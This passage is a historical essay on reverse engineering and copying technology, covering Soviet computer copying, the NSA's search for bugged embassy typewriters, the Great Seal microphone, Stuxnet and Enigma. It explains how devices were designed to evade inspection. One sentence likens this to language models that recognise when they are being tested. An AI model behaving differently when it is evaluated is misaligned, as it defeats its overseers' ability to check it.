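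The engineers needed to copy the IBM machine's instruction set, the list of basic operations a program can use. Two computers that carry out the same instructions with the same results can run the same programs, even if their circuits are quite different. The American codebreakers built the same sort of copy of the Japanese cipher machine, one that only had to give the same output.

Even that was difficult because Soviet electronic components did not match IBM's, and a detailed diagram of IBM's circuits was of little use to engineers who could not get the parts. CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that the designers of the first models tried to follow IBM's methods of doing arithmetic and failed for this reason. When Hungarian users tried to run an IBM program on one of these models, the ES-1020, it did not work. East German engineers had more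 success with their ES-1040, which ran programs without trouble under an unmodified IBM operating system, although some of its internal logic seemed to come from no Western machine. The more successful copy was thus made by engineers who could also design for themselves. The agency also concluded that IBM's technical documents, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad engineers more than the IBM computers they had obtained and studied.

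A working design was of limited use without factories to build it. In the five years to 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies produced only 10 to 15 per cent of the Ryad computers they had planned, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

Soviet engineers met the same difficulty when they copied chips. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, many, and probably most, modelled on American ones. In the cases the agency charted, the Soviet copy appeared four to seven years after the American chip. The copies were not exact, because the engineers had to adapt the designs to what their factories could make. Many Soviet processors were "bit-slice" devices, which split the binary digits of each number among several chips. A single-chip processor is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. The engineers often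 used bit-slice designs with types of circuit for which Western firms considered them inefficient, and the agency took this as a sign of weak manufacturing. The engineers evidently understood the chips well enough to divide a processor's work in a way that suited poorer factories.

The CIA's estimates of the Soviet lag moved in opposite directions for computers and for chips. The chip figures come from another CIA paper, evidently written in the 1980s.

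| | Lag in the mid-1970s | Lag in the 1980s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose computers | about 7 years | about 15 years by the end of the decade (a forecast made in 1980) |
| Microelectronics | about 10 years | about 5 years |

The forecast for computers may have been too gloomy. In its 1985 report, the agency expected the American lead to grow only slightly over the rest of the decade. It put the Soviet Union three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. The agency based these figures on when each side first delivered an equivalent civilian product, and would have added several years if it could have counted quality and quantity too.

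The Soviet Union narrowed the gap in chips while it was buying the equipment to make them, and taking American chips apart would not have been enough. In the late 1970s it acquired thousands of pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and used Western technology to fit out an entire research and production centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow.

A country that copies faithfully can still stay behind forever. If each copy takes six years and the original manufacturer brings out a better design every three, the copyist is always two generations behind, however good the copies are. By the early 1980s, Soviet factories were probably making samples of 64-kilobit memory chips. By the time the CIA wrote its 1985 report, American and Japanese firms had moved on to 256-kilobit chips, which the agency did not expect the Soviets to produce until late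 in the decade. To close the gap, the copyist has to copy faster or learn to design the next generation without waiting for the original. Copying IBM made independent design harder, because each new Ryad model had to remain compatible with the American design.

### The factory at Yerevan

In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory for making plated-wire memory from a Japanese firm. Plated-wire memory stored data in a thin magnetic film on wires. The military liked it because it resisted radiation and kept its contents when the power failed. The firm handed over the factory in Yerevan, ready to run, in December 1976. It also supplied extensive documentation that should have let the Soviets build more factories like it.

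The Soviets had no reverse engineering to do, because they had the product, the machines that made it and the instructions. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first eighteen months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet base metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

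Tacit knowledge is know-how that designers and workers have but that isn't written down or visible in the finished object. Bad metal is a material defect, but it became a serious problem at Yerevan because so much of the relevant know-how lay outside the factory the Soviets had bought. Somebody in the Japanese metal industry knew how to make metal pure and even enough for plating, and since the original factory could order such metal, its manuals had no need to cover the method. Experienced plating engineers might also have known how to adjust the process for worse metal. The Soviets discovered which undocumented skills the factory depended on only when it failed. Even complete success would have left them behind, since the Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memories in the year it handed over the factory.

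Much of this know-how comes from practice. American chip makers told the CIA that many of their improvements came from high output, which quickly revealed the steps that spoiled the most chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so Soviet engineers had far fewer mistakes to learn from.

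Japanese and South Korean companies found a better way to acquire unwritten know-how when they were catching up with the West. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes "know-how" contracts under which foreign firms gave them blueprints, let them see how the factories worked and exchanged staff with them. People can demonstrate things they would never think to write down, but an intelligence service stealing from an adversary can seldom arrange such demonstrations. Even so, Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA estimate that stolen technology could save Soviet weapons designers up to two years on projects at an advanced stage and up to five on those at an early stage.

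### Has copying become harder?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying the best of them is much harder than it used to be, even with global trade and computer espionage. It concludes that China would not easily imitate America's advanced weapons any time soon. The paper rejects the assumption, held by many scholars of international relations, that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

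They compare two rising powers, imperial Germany and China. Before the First World War, Britain built HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with an unprecedented number of heavy guns, and Germany soon had ships to match it. A century later, China was struggling to build a fighter as good as America's stealth aircraft, which are shaped and coated to reflect little radar energy. When Gady asked in an interview for The Diplomat why they had chosen these cases, Andrea Gilli replied that China should be an easy case for the opposing view, because it had enormous foreign investment and trade and made extensive use of espionage. If it still could not catch up, something else must be in the way.

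Their figures on software show how quickly complexity has grown. *Military Technology* (2019), a shorter analysis of theirs, reports that the F-4 Phantom of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 of 2006 used 1.7 million and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Their War on the Rocks article, *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, gives 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a fairly low error rate. At that rate the F-4 would have had about six defects, the F-22 about 10,000 and the F-35 about 33,000. Any of them might be serious, and engineers have to find them one at a time.

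Software is an odd choice of evidence for their case, because a thief can copy a program perfectly, defects included, which is never possible with an engine. But a program for an American fighter is written for American sensors, computers and control surfaces, so a country that cannot copy those exactly has to rewrite it. That country then faces the same problem as Tupolev's engineers with their metric aluminium, except that it has millions of lines to check instead of 105,000 parts.

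Their argument about hardware is more convincing. Mauro Gilli gave Gady a list of tiny errors that can ruin a modern weapon, such as impurities in a turbine blade, a slight change in the diameter of its cooling holes, or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. Even a flawless part can corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to produce the materials and fit everything together. A spy could once have hoped to learn a great deal by abducting a leading engineer, but the knowledge is now scattered among people in many organisations, and no one person has enough of it.

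In *Correspondence* (2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied. Gilli and Gilli say the objection they heard most often was that a government can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. Mauro Gilli answered with the example of China's jet engines. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than 20 billion dollars on them in the previous ten years, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests and its engineers could not work out why. He said money and determination could not replace experience, which took decades to acquire. The Soviet Union had succeeded by determination in the 1940s, he said, because the technology was simpler, but the same approach was failing by the 1970s.

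The record of Soviet copying fits this account, but poor economic management could also explain it. The CIA blamed the Soviet lag in computers mainly on how the economy was run. Managers pursued production quotas at the expense of quality, secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done, and designers worked apart from the factories and sometimes had to redesign products that could not be made. These problems would not have applied in the same way to imperial Germany, which was already one of the world's leading industrial countries when it set out to match the *Dreadnought*. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from complexity. Moreover, Cheung and colleagues, writing in the same year as Gilli and Gilli, attributed a remarkable recovery in China's arms industry mostly to foreign technology and the country's growing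 ability to absorb it.

China's fighters have improved a lot since then. Its first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service with Russian engines, but by 2021 new ones were flying with Chinese engines. China publicly displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. The next month, people photographed two new tailless combat aircraft flying over Chengdu and Shenyang, and in September 2025 Chinese state media showed a naval J-35 taking off by catapult from an aircraft carrier. Nobody can tell from photographs how well these aircraft evade radar or how long their engines last, so China may still be behind in both. But anyone who read the 2019 article as a forecast that China would stay stuck for a long time would have been wrong.

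The article is more convincing as an account of why catching up is slow. China had worked on fighter engines for more than thirty years before it could power the J-20 with its own, and it had far more money and access to foreign technology than the Soviet Union ever had. The tailless aircraft are harder to fit into an argument about imitation, because they don't closely resemble any fighter in American service. Chinese engineers now seem able to attempt a new design without an American original to measure.

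## Devices built to escape inspection

The makers of a listening device have to assume that someone will look for it, so they design it to evade the searchers' methods. Analysts have to find such a device before they can study it, and they may not know it is there. Tupolev's teams, by contrast, knew they had a B-29 in front of them, and Boeing had not designed the plane to prevent measurement.

### The search for the typewriter bugs

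An ally's warning reached the NSA in August 1983. Maneki's history of the bugged embassy typewriters does not name the ally, but Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* identifies it as France, whose technicians had found a Soviet device in a teleprinter at their Moscow embassy that January. The NSA sent analysts to examine the device, and it impressed them. It worked by radio, its operators could control it from a distance, and someone with no technical training could install it quickly. Its components must have come from a large and modern industry, so the analysts assumed the Soviets had made more of them. They also thought the United States would be a high-priority target.

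Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, wanted to replace all the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and search the old equipment in the United States. President Reagan approved this plan, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. The NSA kept it so secret that the ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note when the team arrived. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets turned off the power to the embassy's lift for maintenance, so the Americans carried most of the equipment by hand, about ten tons in and eleven out. They could get only 50 of the 250 typewriters they needed, so they replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices.

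Back at the NSA, technicians inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it, and compared the X-rays with those of a known clean example. Before shipping the new equipment to Moscow, the agency had also taken every item apart and recorded anything unusual, so that inspectors could later tell whether someone had altered it.

Comparing a device with a clean example is a powerful method because the inspector only has to notice a difference and needs no theory of what a bug looks like or how it works. But he must have an example he can trust, and not every difference is a bug. When the NSA's planners obtained diagrams of the embassy's equipment, they often found that the machines delivered to the embassy did not match the diagrams.

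About 25 people took part in the search, six days a week, partly in trailers that at first had no steps or air conditioning. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. Many searchers expected to find one in the cipher equipment, which the team examined first. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter, so he X-rayed the whole machine. A colleague had been discouraging wide use of X-rays because the team had already used 10,000 sheets of film, and Polaroid made only about 3,000 sheets of that type a year. In an earlier version of the history, Maneki quotes this colleague, who was thankful the technician ignored the advice.

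The X-rays showed electronic circuits that did not seem to belong there. The engineers argued the next morning about whether they had found a bug, because some typewriters had a memory that could account for extra circuits. The number of circuits inside a metal bar running the length of the machine persuaded them that they had. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to inspect equipment on site, and searches found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of sixteen.

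### How the implant read the keys

Some NSA managers considered hiring a contractor to work out what the bug did, but the agency's engineers insisted they could do it themselves. They took a bugged typewriter and a clean one apart side by side, filming and photographing each part. One group studied how the bug operated, another removed its circuit boards and measured what it transmitted, and together they drew diagrams of its logic.

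A Selectric has its characters on a ball, in four rows of 22 on most models. Pressing a key moves some of six small metal arms, which together set how far the ball tilts and turns before it strikes the ribbon. Two arms select the row and four control the turn. According to Crypto Museum, the ball turns five steps in one direction if none of these four arms moves, and the arms subtract 1, 2, 2 and 5 steps from that. If the arms that subtract 1 and 5 both move, the ball turns 5 − 1 − 5 = −1, or one step the other way. The ball can stop at eleven positions in each of the four rows, which gives 44 characters. The shift key turns the ball halfway around to reach another 44.

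Anyone who can tell which arms moved can therefore tell which character key the typist pressed. The Soviets replaced the six arms with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced a supporting bar next to the arms with a hollow one that contained magnetic sensors. When an arm moved, the sensors detected its magnet through the wall of the bar. The circuits reduced each reading to a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post.

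Four binary digits have only 16 possible values, too few for 44 positions, so some characters must have shared a code. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the rarer ones shared. A reader could then usually tell from the context which letter was meant. If B and W shared a code, for example, a reader would know that a word that could be either "tbo" or "two" was "two". The NSA's analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text.

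The analysts also learned that the bug could not detect space, tab, shift, backspace or the hyphen, because those keys do not move the six arms. If a secretary typed "Dr Hall re-read it", the most the Soviets could have received was "drhallrereadit". The analysts could say what the bug would do with any key, including the ones it missed, which is good evidence that the NSA understood the mechanism.

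People who had not seen the bug proposed plausible explanations that were wrong. In June 1985 an expert suggested in *Discover* magazine that the Soviets had recorded the sound of the typewriter and measured how long the ball took to turn, a time that differs from letter to letter. That might have worked, but the bug used neither sound nor timing.

Maneki doesn't say how long the reverse engineering took, but the reports in her notes help narrow it down. Her source for how the bug sensed the keys and transmitted its data is the sixth interim report, dated 6 September 1984, so the NSA had probably worked out the main principle within about six and a half weeks of the find. By late October, reports covered the different power supplies and shipping dates. A general evaluation followed on 28 January 1985, just over six months after the find. The report she cites on recovering text from the Selectric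 III, the later of the two bugged models, is dated 19 July 1991, almost seven years after the find, but the analysts may have finished long before then or put the question aside.

### Why earlier inspections failed

An American technician examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found nothing. He assumed that any bug would draw its power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the capacitor that started the motor. According to Maneki, he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by her dates the Soviets had shipped four of the bugged typewriters to Moscow by the end of 1977, and the fourth ran on mains power. The technician must have missed the change to that machine's power supply or not examined the machine at all.

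The same assumption worked in 1984. Later versions of the bug drew power through a modified switch, so the Soviets no longer depended on batteries, but the modification added the extra coil that the technician noticed. A battery-powered version would have had a normal switch.

Inspectors had other clues. In 1978 they found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. Crypto Museum reports that its dimensions suited signals at 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three frequency bands the bugs used. The Soviets also forbade their own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters, but the State Department did nothing to protect its machines. The department also routinely destroyed records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the bugged typewriters, and nobody can say with confidence how much the Soviets learned.

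Many of the inspectors' instruments dated from the 1950s. Their spectrum analysers, which show the strength of radio signals at different frequencies, were too slow to register such a short burst. Newer analysers with memory might have caught it, but only if the typewriter and the bug were both on and the analyser was tuned to the right band.

Better instruments might still have failed, because the Soviets evidently knew how American inspectors worked. They set the bugs to transmit close to the frequencies of local television stations, where the bursts were hard to tell from noise. The inspectors had a nonlinear detector, which sends out a radio signal and picks up multiples of its frequency. Electronic components produce these multiples even when switched off, but the bug contained filters to suppress them. The bar looked like a single piece of metal, and the engineers who studied it could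 not see with the naked eye that it opened. The Soviets could also turn the bugs off by remote control while inspectors were in the area. Researchers now face a similar difficulty with language models that recognise when they are being tested.

Comparing X-rays worked despite all these precautions because an X-ray can reveal a bug whether or not it is switched on or transmitting. A bar filled with circuits would not look solid on film, however well the Soviets disguised its outside.

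### The Great Seal microphone

An earlier Soviet device had no power supply for searchers to find. By the usual account, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States on 4 August 1945. The carving had a microphone inside, and he hung it in his residence. In 1951 a British radio operator monitoring Soviet air force traffic heard the British air attaché speaking, and soon afterwards an American had a similar experience. Repeated searches found nothing.

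*The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) describes how Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, found the bug in September 1952. He thought the Soviets had removed their bugs before earlier searches, so he came to the residence as a house guest and had his instruments sent ahead. While the ambassador dictated an unclassified text, Bezjian searched with a receiver that picked up a wide range of frequencies at once. He traced a signal to the wall behind the carving. That night he slept with the device under his pillow so nobody could steal it.

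It was a copper cylinder less than an inch across, with a nine-inch antenna and a very thin metal membrane over one end. It had no battery and no wires. The Soviets aimed a strong radio beam at it from outside the building, at about 1,700 megahertz. The cylinder resonated at that frequency, as a wine glass rings at one note. Speech made the membrane vibrate, which slightly changed the cylinder's resonant frequency and so the strength of the signal it sent back. A receiver outside turned these variations into sound. When the beam was off, the device sent out nothing. Since the carving was a gift, inspectors also had no copy without a bug to compare it with.

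American specialists understood the device quickly. The FBI's laboratory examined it on 16 and 17 September. Its own instruments did not go above 400 megahertz, so it borrowed others for a day. By 23 September, about two weeks after the discovery, it had correctly reported how the device worked. On 3 October the Naval Research Laboratory supplied equipment for finding similar devices, and by 1 December the FBI had two working replicas.

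Peter Wright, a British scientist who later worked for the security service MI5, told a different story in his memoirs, writing that the Americans were baffled and that he solved the problem for them in ten weeks. Crypto Museum's *SATYR* casts doubt on this because FBI files released since show that several American laboratories were studying the device and had built replicas. Wright may well have worked out the answer himself without knowing that others already had it. By his account, he then needed about 18 months to develop a British version, which MI5 called SATYR, along with its transmitter and receiver.

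Making the device reliably took much longer. The CIA paid a Dutch laboratory to develop listening devices of this type, and Crypto Museum's *EC Pulsed Cavity* dates the laboratory's work on a close equivalent of the Soviet microphone to between 1954 and 1965. Reuvers and Simons report that the laboratory did not have a dependable version that it could reproduce until the end of that period. The CIA did use other devices from the same programme earlier, against the Soviet embassy in The Hague in 1958. Two replicas took twelve weeks and a reproducible device took thirteen years, a gap much like the one the Germans faced with the magnetron.

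Reuvers and Simons also show how much it matters to have the device itself. Two engineers working only from published descriptions of the microphone later argued, with detailed calculations, that it probably transmitted at three times the frequency of the beam. They thought reflections from the building would otherwise have drowned out its signal. The FBI's technical report, declassified in 2019, shows that it transmitted at the same frequency as the beam.

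### Stuxnet

Analysts can make as many copies of a program as they need, run it as often as they like, stop it at any instruction and read every byte. Much can remain unclear even so, as with Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security firm in Belarus, found Stuxnet on a customer's computer in Iran. The firm soon worked out that the worm spread on USB sticks, using a previously unknown flaw in Windows that let it run as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. Stuxnet carried a digital signature from a Taiwanese hardware company's certificate, so Windows treated part of it as trustworthy. In July a German researcher noticed that it looked for Siemens software used to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories and power stations.

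By the end of September, analysts had explained most of the code. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec, describes how it worked. They did the analysis without the AI systems that now help people take software apart. Stuxnet replaced a file that the Siemens software used to communicate with a controller. The genuine file offered 109 functions. Stuxnet's version passed 93 of them on to the original and intercepted the other 16, including those for reading and writing the controller's program. This let Stuxnet add its own instructions to the controller and hide them from an engineer who tried to read them back. The analysts could compare the two files, but an engineer at the plant who trusted his screen had nothing to compare it with.

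They could not yet say which machinery the instructions were meant to damage. Running Stuxnet did not help, because it altered a controller only if the attached equipment matched a particular configuration. The analysts could read the conditions in the code, but these were given only as numbers. In September Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, recognised that Stuxnet was a weapon against one specific installation, and guessed that the target was the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Others suggested Natanz. About 60 per cent of the infected computers Symantec knew of were in Iran, which was consistent with both guesses.

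In November a Dutch expert on the network that connects such equipment answered Symantec's public request for help. With his advice, the analysts realised that two of the numbers identified frequency converters from one manufacturer in Finland and another in Iran. These devices control the speed of electric motors. Stuxnet acted only if there were at least 33 of them, running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few industrial processes need such high speeds, but gas centrifuges for enriching uranium do. Stuxnet raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, later dropped it to 2, and then set it to 1,064.

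The last piece of evidence that Stuxnet targeted Natanz came from outside the code. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, pointed out that 1,064 hertz was the normal operating frequency of Iran's centrifuges and that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. Another part of Stuxnet contained data in groups of 164, the number of centrifuges in each linked set, or cascade, at Natanz. Analysts took about five months to get from the first sample to the frequency converters, mostly because they were unfamiliar with the plant. They could not have learned what the numbers meant from the code alone, because that information was in equipment catalogues and inspectors' reports.

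Even then, the analysts did not fully understand that other part, which was incomplete in the versions they had. In February 2013 Symantec described an older version, which someone had submitted to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007. It contained the missing attack, which closed valves on the centrifuges so that pressure built up inside. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, published in November 2013, explained how the attack deceived the operators. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack. Analysts had needed more than three years and the older version to explain the program, even though it was easy to copy.

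### The Farewell affair

Someone can also mislead an adversary by letting him find a device and mistake it for a genuine one. American officials reportedly did this to the Soviet Union in the 1980s by passing flawed technology to the people stealing it.

The beginning of the story is well documented. In 1981 and early 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence nearly 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to collect Western technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents showed what the Soviets had obtained and still wanted, and identified many of the officers responsible. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983.

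The evidence for the deception comes mainly from people who took part in it or knew those who did. Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in a CIA journal, that he proposed the deception to the CIA's director in January 1982. The Americans knew what the Soviets wanted, so they could supply versions that would pass inspection and fail later. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, defective turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He was in a position to know that the programme existed, but he published no technical records or Soviet reports to confirm its effects.

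The evidence for the best-known claim is much weaker. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary and National Security Council staff member, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the CIA had planted faulty control software that blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982, with the force of three kilotons of TNT. Weiss's article mentions turbines but no explosion. A former head of the KGB in the region replied that the only such accident he knew of that year happened in April, resulted from poor construction, and was repaired within a day. He had his own reasons to deny an American success, but no independent record of the explosion Reed described has appeared.

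Reed also argued that once the Soviets suspected some of their stolen technology, they could no longer trust any of it. This is plausible even if the pipeline never exploded. An engineer can test whether a stolen chip does what he expects today, but to find a fault designed to appear later, he would want a clean chip for comparison. If all his chips came through the same suppliers, he could not tell which were clean.

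## How long the work took

The efforts described so far took between one day and thirteen years. The table groups them by level of result. Durations normally run from first access, but for Knickebein, Tunny and Sturgeon they run from the intercepts that made the solution possible, and for the SA-2 and SA-6 from aircraft losses.

| Case | Kind of gap | Access | Result | Clock | Elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
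| German magnetic mine | Design details | Captured mine | Described | 23 to 24 November 1939 | About 1 day |
| Great Seal microphone | Unfamiliar design | The device | Described | September 1952 | About 2 weeks |
| MiG-25 | Design details | The aircraft, on the ground | Described in part | 6 to 22 September 1976 | 16 days |
| Moscow missile radar | Unfamiliar design | Photographs | Described | August 1955 | About 3 weeks |
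| Typewriter bug | Unknown component | The device | Described | 23 July to 6 September 1984 | 6½ weeks |
| Stuxnet | Unfamiliar plant | The whole program | Described in part | June to November 2010 | 5 months |
| SA-2 fuze | Unknown component | Signals drawn out by drones | Described | 24 July 1965 to 13 February 1966 | Nearly 7 months |
| Knickebein | Unfamiliar design | Intercepts, prisoners | Predicted | 5 to 21 June 1940 | 16 days |
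| Akutan Zero | Unknown performance | The aircraft, in flight | Predicted | 10 July to 20 September 1942 | 10 weeks |
| Tunny | Unfamiliar design | Messages | Predicted | 30 August 1941 to early 1942 | About 5 months |
| Sturgeon T52d | Unfamiliar design | Messages | Predicted | July 1943 to June 1944 | 11 months |
| PURPLE | Unfamiliar design | Messages | Predicted | 20 February 1939 to 27 September 1940 | 19 months |
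| SIGABA | Unfamiliar design | Messages | None | March to September 1944 | Abandoned after 6 months |
| MiG-21 | Unknown performance | The aircraft, in flight | Countered, by tactics | 23 January to 8 April 1968 | 11 weeks |
| H2S, by a detector | Manufacturing skill | Wreckage | Countered | 3 February to 11 September 1943 | 7 months |
| Moscow missile radar | Unfamiliar design | Photographs, a mock-up | Countered in tests | August 1955 to 1958 | About 3 years |
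| SA-6 | Unfamiliar design | Combat, later intelligence | Countered | October 1973 to June 1982 | Nearly 9 years |
| H2S magnetron | Manufacturing skill | Wreckage | One copy | 3 February to 17 March 1943 | 6 weeks |
| Great Seal microphone | Manufacturing skill | The device | Two copies | September to 1 December 1952 | 12 weeks |
| H2S, as Berlin A | Manufacturing skill | Wreckage | About 35 sets | 3 February 1943 to 1 July 1944 | 17 months |
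| B-29 | Manufacturing skill | Three aircraft | First flight of the copy | 29 July 1944 to 19 May 1947 | 34 months |
| Sidewinder | Unfamiliar design | Unexploded missile | Copy in service | 24 September 1958 to 1961 | About 3 years |
| Great Seal microphone | Manufacturing skill | The device | Dependable copies | 1952 to 1965 | About 13 years |

Describing a system was usually quick, with a median of three weeks across the seven descriptions. In the three fastest cases, the analysts had the object itself. Prediction took from 16 days to 19 months. The times for countering vary even more, partly because the SA-6 figure is only the interval between two wars. Building one or two working copies took weeks, while building copies fit for regular use took between 17 months and 13 years.

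The sample does not establish that analysts work faster from hardware than from signals. The slow cases at the level of prediction are all cipher machines, which their designers built to resist this kind of study, and American analysts explained the Moscow radar from photographs in three weeks. There are also too few cases of each kind of gap to tell which takes longest, and the teams differed in size, skill and urgency. The figure for SIGABA is a lower limit because the Germans stopped working on it.

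Comparisons within a single case are safer. For example, German work on the magnetron, detector and radar all started from the same British wreckage. Even within one case, the measured time depends on the starting date. British intelligence first heard the name Knickebein from prisoners in March 1940, and counting from then gives more than three months instead of 16 days.

### The race against replacement

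Analysts can succeed and still be too late. Let A be the analysis time, B the further time needed to build a response and bring it into use, and R the replacement time, counted like A from first access. The finding is useful only if

A + B < R

and it then stays useful for R − (A + B).

For PURPLE, A was 19 months. B was close to zero, because the team's result was the ability to read messages. Japanese diplomats were still using the machine when the war ended in August 1945, so R was about 78 months and the Americans could use their solution for about 59 months. If the Japanese had changed designs every 18 months, the first translations would have come a month after the machine went out of service. Developers of AI models often replace them in less than 18 months.

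The typewriter bugs are harder to score. The Soviets introduced a new generation roughly every two years, and the NSA's engineers finished in six and a half weeks, long before another was likely to make their work obsolete. But a listening device does damage from the day it is installed. Of the 93 months between the first deployment and the discovery, 82 had passed before the NSA heard the ally's warning, and the search took the other 11. Searching twice as fast would have shortened the whole period by about 6 per cent.

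The Americans also removed the typewriters from the embassy's most sensitive offices on suspicion alone, which put the bugs in them out of action months before anyone found one.

### The fourth rotor

An adversary can also change a system that analysts have already solved, as the German navy did in 1942 with the Enigma cipher machine on its submarines.

Enigma sent an electric current through a plugboard and three rotors, wheels whose wiring replaced one letter with another. A reflector then sent the current back through the rotors by a different path. The three rotors could stand in 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. The German navy chose three rotors each day from a set of eight, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. The British were able to read the submarines' messages after a boarding party captured U-110 in May 1941, with its machine, its codebooks and keys valid until the end of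 June (Wilcox, 2024, *Solving the Enigma*, an NSA history). That summer, Bletchley Park read the messages as soon as the Germans did.

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, noticed that they were sinking fewer ships and suspected that the Allies were reading his orders. The high command assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but he had a fourth rotor added anyway. His submarines still had to communicate with the rest of the navy, so the new rotor had a neutral position in which the machine worked like the old three-rotor machine.

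Bletchley learned of the change in advance. In December 1941 a submarine used the four-rotor machine too early to send a message, then repeated the message using only three rotors, which let the analysts work out the wiring of the fourth. The British already understood the new machine when the submarines changed over in February 1942, but they could not read its messages for about ten months.

They lacked a fast enough way to find the settings. Bletchley's bombes, the machines that tested rotor positions, were built for three rotors. The fastest drum on a British bombe turned about 100 times a minute and tested 26 positions per turn, so one arrangement of rotors took about seven minutes. A fourth rotor would have raised that to about three hours. To try all 336 arrangements, one bombe would have needed 41 days instead of 38 hours. In terms of the inequality, A was over before the new machine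 entered service, and the whole delay was in B.

The Germans sank 216 ships off the American east coast between January and March 1942, but the fourth rotor was only one possible cause. Some of the sinkings came before the rotor was introduced. American merchant ships were also sailing without escorts past brightly lit towns, and German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher.

On 30 October 1942 HMS Petard forced U-559 to the surface near Port Said. Two of Petard's crew, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, swam over and handed documents to a third, Tommy Brown, until the submarine sank with Fasson and Grazier inside. The papers included the codebooks for short signals and weather reports. Using them, Bletchley discovered on 13 December that the submarines put the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they sent weather reports, because the weather stations on shore had only three-rotor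 machines. The analysts could now find the three-rotor settings with the bombes they had, and then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor. For each arrangement of the rotors, that meant at most 17,576 + 26 = 17,602 trials instead of 456,976.

The analysts could now usually read messages after about 36 hours, though it sometimes took ten days. On 10 March 1943 a new edition of the weather codebook made the messages unreadable again. The analysts regained access nine days later by using the other codebook from U-559, but by the end of June only a four-rotor bombe could find the settings.

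The replacement time depends partly on what the adversary believes. Before acting on a decrypted message, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the target so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA article declassified in 2007, the Germans had better evidence that their messages were being read, but explained it away. In Poland in 1939 they captured decrypted copies of their own messages. Their experts found a real weakness in the way operators sent Enigma's starting position, but doubted that the Poles had used it, because the attack would have required a special machine or a long punched-card operation. The Poles had in fact built a special machine. In August 1943 a German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading the orders to submarines, but the navy's command blamed radar and treason. It kept changing Enigma's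 procedures but never gave up the machine.

### Bombes and Colossus

The mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the design of Enigma in several months of calculation, with the help of documents that a German official sold to French intelligence. The machines that followed only sped up the daily search for settings. The first of them, the Polish bomba, found settings in two hours or less until 1938, when the Germans began choosing three rotors from five instead of using the same three. This raised the number of rotor arrangements from 6 to 60, and the Poles could not build enough machinery to keep up.

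The bomba also depended on how German operators sent the starting position, a procedure the Germans could change at any time. Wilcox explains that Alan Turing avoided this dependence by designing the British bombe to work from a guess at part of the message. For each rotor position, the machine's circuits traced what the guess implied. If it implied that the plugboard connected one letter to two others, the position was impossible. Gordon Welchman added a circuit that used the fact that if A is plugged to E, E is plugged to A. Together, the two ideas left only a few positions for people to check on a copy of Enigma. The first operational bombe arrived in August 1940, and the British used about 210 during the war.

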